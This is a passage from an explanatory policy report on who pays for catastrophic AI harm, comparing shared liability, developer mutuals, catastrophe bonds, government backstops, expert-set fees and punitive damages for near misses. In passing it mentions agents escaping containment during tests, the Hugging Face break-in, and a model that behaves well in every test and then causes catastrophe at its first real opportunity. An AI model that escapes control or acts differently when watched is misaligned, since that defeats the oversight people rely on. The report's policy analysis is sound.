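The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has focused on liability. Its model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for disasters that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do at least $1 billion of property damage. If several developers contributed to the AI model, each would be liable for the whole sum.

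The institute's summary proposes no insurance requirement and no liability cap. Victims would find it easier to win in court, but if a developer with $30 billion caused $240 billion of harm, victims would still collect at most an eighth of their losses.

The US government has refused to protect developers from liability. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that AI companies had warned of an extinction-level risk while asking the government to relieve them of liability. "We will not do that," he said. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent also held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. His position is compatible with Weil's plan, but he might regard a cap like the one Trout proposed in 2024 as a liability shield.

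In October a new White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". It threatened unspecified consequences for those that did not, according to Eastland. A developer that had run out of money could not comply even under that threat.

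## Who would pay for losses above the guarantee

Suppose a frontier AI developer has $30 billion and a $2 billion insurance policy, and one of its tests causes $100 billion of harm. The developer and its insurer can pay $32 billion between them. The victims bear the other $68 billion unless someone else pays. Researchers have proposed several ways to cover this shortfall or to make such a disaster less likely.

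| Proposal | Who pays | When they pay | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared liability | The other frontier developers | After the disaster | None proposed |
| Insurer owned by developers | Its members | Mostly beforehand | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors | Beforehand | $350 million to $500 million at first |
| Government backstop | Taxpayers | After the disaster | Whatever Congress sets |
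| State insurance with fees | Developers, then taxpayers | Fees beforehand, the rest afterwards | None proposed |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer at fault | After a small accident | Whatever courts allow |

### Making the other developers pay

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, all the other frontier developers should pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on the state guaranty associations that make insurers cover the customers of a failed competitor.

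Riskier developers would owe more. Friedman suggests measuring risk with a formula based on computing power, the size of a developer's models and its revenue from AI. With invented scores, four other developers would split the $68 billion like this:

| Developer | Risk score | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $27.2 billion |
| B | 30 | $20.4 billion |
| C | 20 | $13.6 billion |
| D | 10 | $6.8 billion |

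If A halved its score, it would owe $17 billion. But Friedman's suggested inputs mostly measure a developer's size, so A could lower its score by training smaller models but not by containing its tests better.

The plan's main effect on safety would come from developers watching one another. If an inspection cut the yearly chance of this disaster from 0.002 to 0.0018, it would save the four developers $13.6 million a year in expected payments, but would save the insurer with the $2 billion policy only $400,000. Friedman also expects developers to share more of their safety tools, because under his plan each would gain whenever a rival became safer. At present, a developer earns little from inventing a tool that rivals can copy.

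As with reactor owners, each developer might leave the work to the others. If the inspection cost $10 million, even A would save only $5.4 million by paying for it alone. A poor developer also has less reason to take part. If D has $3 billion, it would go bankrupt before paying its full $6.8 billion share, so it would ignore the $3.8 billion it could not pay.

Friedman considers whether a developer would become careless because its rivals would pay. His simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the developer at fault has run out of money. That developer would still lose everything in a large disaster, so the plan gives it no new reason to take less care. But he warns that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety work, or let a less scrupulous company buy the developer's technology and hire its staff. The law could instead make the rivals pay once damages passed a fixed sum, and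 treat their money as a loan to the developer at fault.

Timing is a harder problem for the plan, because all the developers could lose customers after a disaster, just as they owed $68 billion. A yearly limit on payments, like the one for reactor owners, would keep more developers solvent but make victims wait longer. Friedman acknowledges that the plan also does nothing for victims who cannot win a claim against the developer at fault.

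### An insurer owned by the developers

Developers could put money aside before a disaster by forming a mutual, the kind of insurer that Trout recommended for his $2 billion mandate. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose one that would also enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. All three work for the same AI insurer.

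A mutual pays only up to its policy limits, so it would leave part of a very large loss unpaid. If it paid $20 billion towards the disaster in the example, on top of the existing policy, the gap would fall from $68 billion to $48 billion. Saving $20 billion would take 20 years without a claim at the $1 billion a year in premiums estimated earlier, so members might have to promise to pay more after a disaster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests working with ordinary insurers and reinsurers but does not expect them to supply most of the money.

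Trout finds that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their members. Members share information more readily with an insurer they own, and they keep the savings from research that prevents accidents. Developers could also lend engineers to a mutual, as nuclear companies lend theirs to their own joint bodies. Friedman suggests that a mutual could offer basic cover to members that meet minimum standards and sell further cover to those that take more precautions.

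Voluntary membership in a mutual would probably leave out the developers that most need watching. Careless developers would not want inspections, and careful ones would not want to pay for careless members. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that Elon Musk's xAI has not joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates some work on risk. A law that required insurance and banned captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure) would make it much harder to stay out of a mutual.

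A mutual with no competitors might also try to keep safety standards low. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do. If research showed that a much safer method was practical, every member that had not adopted it could lose more lawsuits. Trout therefore expects such an insurer to bring the worst members up to the usual standard but to be less interested in raising that standard. Strict liability would largely remove this problem, because members would owe damages even if their methods were common in the industry.

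### Cooperation and antitrust law

Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to conspire against their customers, could hinder both plans. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may stop developers from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly help.

Much depends on what the developers agree to do. A rule that members must isolate their agents before a hacking test has an obvious safety purpose. An agreement to delay new models until next year might prevent an accident, but it would also protect the members from competition. A rule that members must spend $50 million on audits could exclude a small rival even if it was safe.

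Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would survive the "rule of reason", under which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. He would still write an antitrust exemption into the law to remove doubt. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for such an exemption "a ruse".

US law exempts some insurance practices from antitrust rules. JD Supra, which publishes legal analysis, explains that courts usually exempt core activities such as setting premiums and handling claims. They ask whether a practice spreads risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and customer, and whether it involves only the insurance industry. A mutual's premiums would probably qualify, but an agreement between its members about which models to release probably would not, because the members are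 AI companies.

Developers could also ask the Justice Department for its opinion, in a "business review letter", before they act. ProMarket, which covers competition policy, recommends these letters for a group of companies that cooperate on defence against AI-enabled attacks. A letter about one specific agreement would give developers less certainty than an exemption, but would make it harder for them to disguise a cartel as cooperation on safety.

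### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers also pass some of their largest risks to investors, mainly through catastrophe bonds that cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Here is an example for an AI developer, with invented figures:

1. Investors pay $400 million to a separate company set up for the bond, which keeps the money in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors 12% a year, or $48 million.
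3. If no disaster happens in three years, the investors get their $400 million back and have earned $144 million.
4. If a disaster that meets the bond's conditions happens, the separate company uses the $400 million to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.

Victims do not depend on the investors' ability to pay after an accident, because the money has already been set aside. Setting it aside also makes the cover expensive. If the chance of losing the whole $400 million is 2% a year, the expected payout is $8 million a year, and the developer pays six times that, or $48 million.

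Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds for frontier developers. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that amount to attract investors, so the yearly payment is 10% to 14% of the cover. Five developers that each spent $10 million a year could together buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would equal about 7% of the $68 billion gap. In cyber insurance, catastrophe bonds supply about 0.5% of the cover, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

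To encourage care, Reti and Weil would charge each developer according to a "Catastrophic Risk Index", a safety score based on independent assessments. A developer buying $100 million of cover would pay $4 million more a year at a rate of 14% than at 10%. This difference is small compared with the hundreds of millions that Reti and Weil say developers already spend each year on safety and compliance. They suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could run the index. Weil objects to auditors paid by developers, and the same objection would apply to a consortium funded by developers.

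### Triggers, investors and prices

A bond must define exactly what counts as a disaster. Reti and Weil compare three kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Damages awarded by a court | Pays for proven harm | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set amount | Pays quickly | The event may not match the harm |
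| Total AI losses across the industry | No need to establish which developer was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of others' failures |

A bond that paid whenever agents escaped from a test might have paid out after the Hugging Face break-in, although the known damage was limited. It would have paid nothing if a model that hadn't escaped had helped someone make a biological weapon. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when a measurable event occurs and releasing it by court ruling.

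Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane rarely causes a stock market crash. An AI disaster could well cause one, so investors would lose on the bond and on their shares together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the leading AI companies account for about three quarters of the return on the main US share index since ChatGPT's launch. Reti and Weil reply that investors could limit that loss by betting against technology shares. That protection costs money, so investors would want the developer to pay them more.

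Reti and Weil add that if nobody buys the bonds at a plausible price, the risk may be higher than developers or regulators assumed. But it is hard to infer from the price how much investors expect to lose. With an annual payment of 12%, they could expect to lose 4% a year and want 8% for the uncertainty, or expect to lose 1% and want 11%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that developers know far more about their systems than investors do, so someone would still have to assess the risk before a sale.

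The price also does not reflect how large a disaster might be. Investors in a $400 million bond lose $400 million whether the harm is $1 billion or $16 trillion, so they would demand the same return for either risk if the two were equally likely.

### A government backstop

Only a government could pay most of a loss of several hundred billion dollars. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for AI but introduce it in stages. Private insurance and an industry pool would pay before taxpayers did. Before authorizing the backstop, the government would collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers refuse to cover.

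Suppose private insurance paid $500 million of the $100 billion loss and the industry pool paid $20 billion. Taxpayers would pay the remaining $79.5 billion if the law protected the developer's own $30 billion, as the nuclear liability cap protects reactor owners' money. If the developer had to use up that money first, taxpayers would pay $49.5 billion, and the developer would have a much stronger reason to prevent the disaster.

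CSIS wants the law to specify in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and which official decides. After the NotPetya attack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024. CSIS is mainly concerned with a fault in a widely used model that harms thousands of businesses at once. If Congress limited the backstop to such faults, the backstop might not cover losses caused by agents that escaped during a test.

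The US terrorism insurance programme is one model. Congress created it in 2002, after insurers had excluded terrorism from many policies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how the lack of cover grounded airlines and stopped large building projects, because contracts and loans required terrorism insurance.

Under the rules in force since 2020, an insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the programme covers. The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that, until total losses in a year reach $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $5 billion in terrorism claims would pay $1.16 billion, and the government would pay $3.84 billion.

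The government can recover some of this money later through a surcharge on policies, but it charges insurers nothing beforehand. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme a "straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has led to less care. The paper prefers the nuclear scheme, in which the industry pays for a large layer of losses itself.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises the related objection that state-backed compensation for AI could leave taxpayers with the losses while developers keep the profits. It finds that full state funding has more support among scholars where a government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. That reasoning might justify public cover for a test that a government requested, but hardly for one that a developer ran to improve its own product.

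### Bailouts that nobody has promised

Refusing to create a backstop would not fully protect taxpayers, because developers may expect a rescue anyway.

In the earlier model of care, a developer with $30 billion at stake would spend $34 million to prevent a $100 billion disaster, leaving $33 million in expected harm. If it thought the government had a 50% chance of rescuing it in full, it would act as if it had only $15 billion at stake. It would then spend $27 million, and expected harm would double to $67 million. The prospect of a rescue would therefore increase the risk, and taxpayers would collect no fee for it.

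The best argument for an explicit scheme is that a government expecting to pay anyway can charge developers in advance and demand safeguards in return. But the fee has to reflect the risk. Trout considers flat-rate funds, such as the one for oil spills, reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

### State insurance with fees set by experts

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory state scheme for developers whose models use more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and experts, including the developers, would estimate their likelihood in a regular survey. For example, if a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million.

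Developers know the most about their models but would save money by understating the danger. Trout proposes countering this incentive with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

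In this invented survey, experts choose between two estimates. The score is the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share.

| Estimated chance of disaster | Average predicted share of answers | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 30% | +0.41 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80% | 70% | −0.13 |

An expert who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 will usually treat that belief as a sign that others have seen the same evidence. She therefore expects her answer to be more common than the average expert predicts, so she expects to earn the most by giving it. The same reasoning applies to an expert who believes the lower figure. Experts also earn more for accurate predictions, which discourages them from guessing. Each expert does best by answering honestly, as long as she believes enough of the others will too.

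The fees a developer might save could easily exceed this reward. Trout suggests offering much larger rewards, or having the agency ignore a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee. Developers could still agree to understate the risk to lower everyone's fees, so he would fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure that most respondents were independent. A developer whose answers affected only its rivals' fees might instead exaggerate the risk to raise those fees.

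Honest experts can also be wrong. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000, the fee should be $1 billion, and charging $100 million would subsidize every training run by $900 million. The agency would also have to decide how to combine the experts' answers. In the earlier example of five experts who disagreed about a $10 billion disaster, the expected loss was 22 times as high using the average of their answers as it was using the median. A government that wanted to keep fees low for AI developers could choose the median and still say that it had followed the experts.

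Trout criticises the old government fees for nuclear cover because they depended only on a reactor's power, so an operator could not lower them by running its plant more safely. The fee he proposes has some of the same weakness because he recommends basing it on computing power. A developer that ran a hundred hacking tests without safeguards might pay the same as one that ran none, unless the agency added a charge for tests.

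He would spend the fees on safety research that developers choose together. Under his matching formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula directs public money to research that several developers find useful.

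### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that when a small accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. The developer might be able to pay these damages even if it could never pay for an actual catastrophe.

Suppose a test has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $5 million break-in and a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The developer has $30 billion.

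| Harm | Expected cost per test |
|---|---|
| Break-in | $50,000 |
| Disaster, the $30 billion that the developer can pay | $30,000 |
| Disaster, the $970 billion that it cannot pay | $970,000 |

Without punitive damages, the developer expects to pay $80,000 per test, although the expected harm is $1.05 million. A disaster would leave $970 billion unpaid. There are 10,000 break-ins for every disaster, so a court could add one ten-thousandth of that sum, or $97 million, in punitive damages for each break-in, which the developer can afford. Each test has a 1 in 100 chance of a break-in, so this adds $970,000 to the developer's expected cost per test, raising it to the full $1.05 million.

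Now suppose better containment costs $400,000 per test and halves the chance of each event. The developer would buy it only if punitive damages applied, because it would save $525,000 in expected payments with them and $40,000 without them.

The punitive damages would normally go to the victims of the break-in, not into a fund for the victims of a later disaster, so they work only by changing what developers do beforehand.

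Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate due process under the US Constitution. In the example, the punitive damages are about 19 times the ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten times the ordinary damages or more would be constitutional. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit, which would exclude almost all the victims of the imagined disaster. Weil's side can cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million award on top of $19,000 in ordinary damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. A legislature might avoid some of these difficulties by creating a separate penalty for near misses.

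Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. A jury would award $970 million if it thought one break-in in 1,000 would become a disaster, but $9.7 million if it thought one in 100,000 would. Trout expects such estimates to vary so widely that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in better safety.

Large penalties could also discourage developers from reporting near misses. A developer that discovered an escape before anyone else would know that disclosing it might cost $97 million. The damages would have to come with rules that required reporting and punished concealment more heavily.

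A model might behave well in every test and then cause a catastrophe the first time it had a real opportunity. There would be no earlier, smaller accident to sue over, so the developer would pay nothing for the risk. Trout's fee would at least apply, because the developer would pay it before anything went wrong.

### Harm that money cannot repair

Money can replace a damaged computer or cover a hospital bill, but it cannot bring back the dead, make medical records private again after thousands of people have copied them, or undo the release of a virus that is spreading between countries. Trout notes that even governments could not pay for a disaster that ended humanity.

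A fee could still discourage a developer from risking a loss that nobody could compensate. At $7.5 million per life, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $60,000 trillion. If a test had a one in a million chance of causing them, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $60 billion, and hardly any developer would run the test. At one in a billion, the fee would be $60 million, which the largest developers could easily afford. The decision would depend on a probability that nobody can measure to within a factor of 1,000, and if the estimate were too low, no later payment could make up for the deaths.

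This is the argument for deciding directly which tests may take place. Regulators could require a permit for dangerous tests and grant it only if the developer shows that its agents cannot reach the internet and that staff can stop them. They could also limit the number of agents or how long agents run without review, and ban tests whose worst outcome nobody could contain. Regulators already combine such rules with guarantees, as California does by barring self-driving trucks from hauling fuel tankers.

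Regulators would lack much of the information that insurers lack. Friedman argues that AI changes faster than governments can write rules and that developers know more than the officials who oversee them. But regulators can issue permits with less precise knowledge of the risk than insurers need to set prices. For example, an official can check whether a test system is connected to the internet without knowing whether the chance of disaster is one in a million or one in a billion.

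Limits and bans also have drawbacks that a guarantee does not. Stopping a test may delay a useful medicine, or leave a dangerous ability undiscovered until customers have the model. Developers might move the test to a country without the ban. The case for a ban is therefore strongest when a developer could learn the same thing from a safer test, or when the test could do irreversible harm that far outweighs the value of anything it might reveal.
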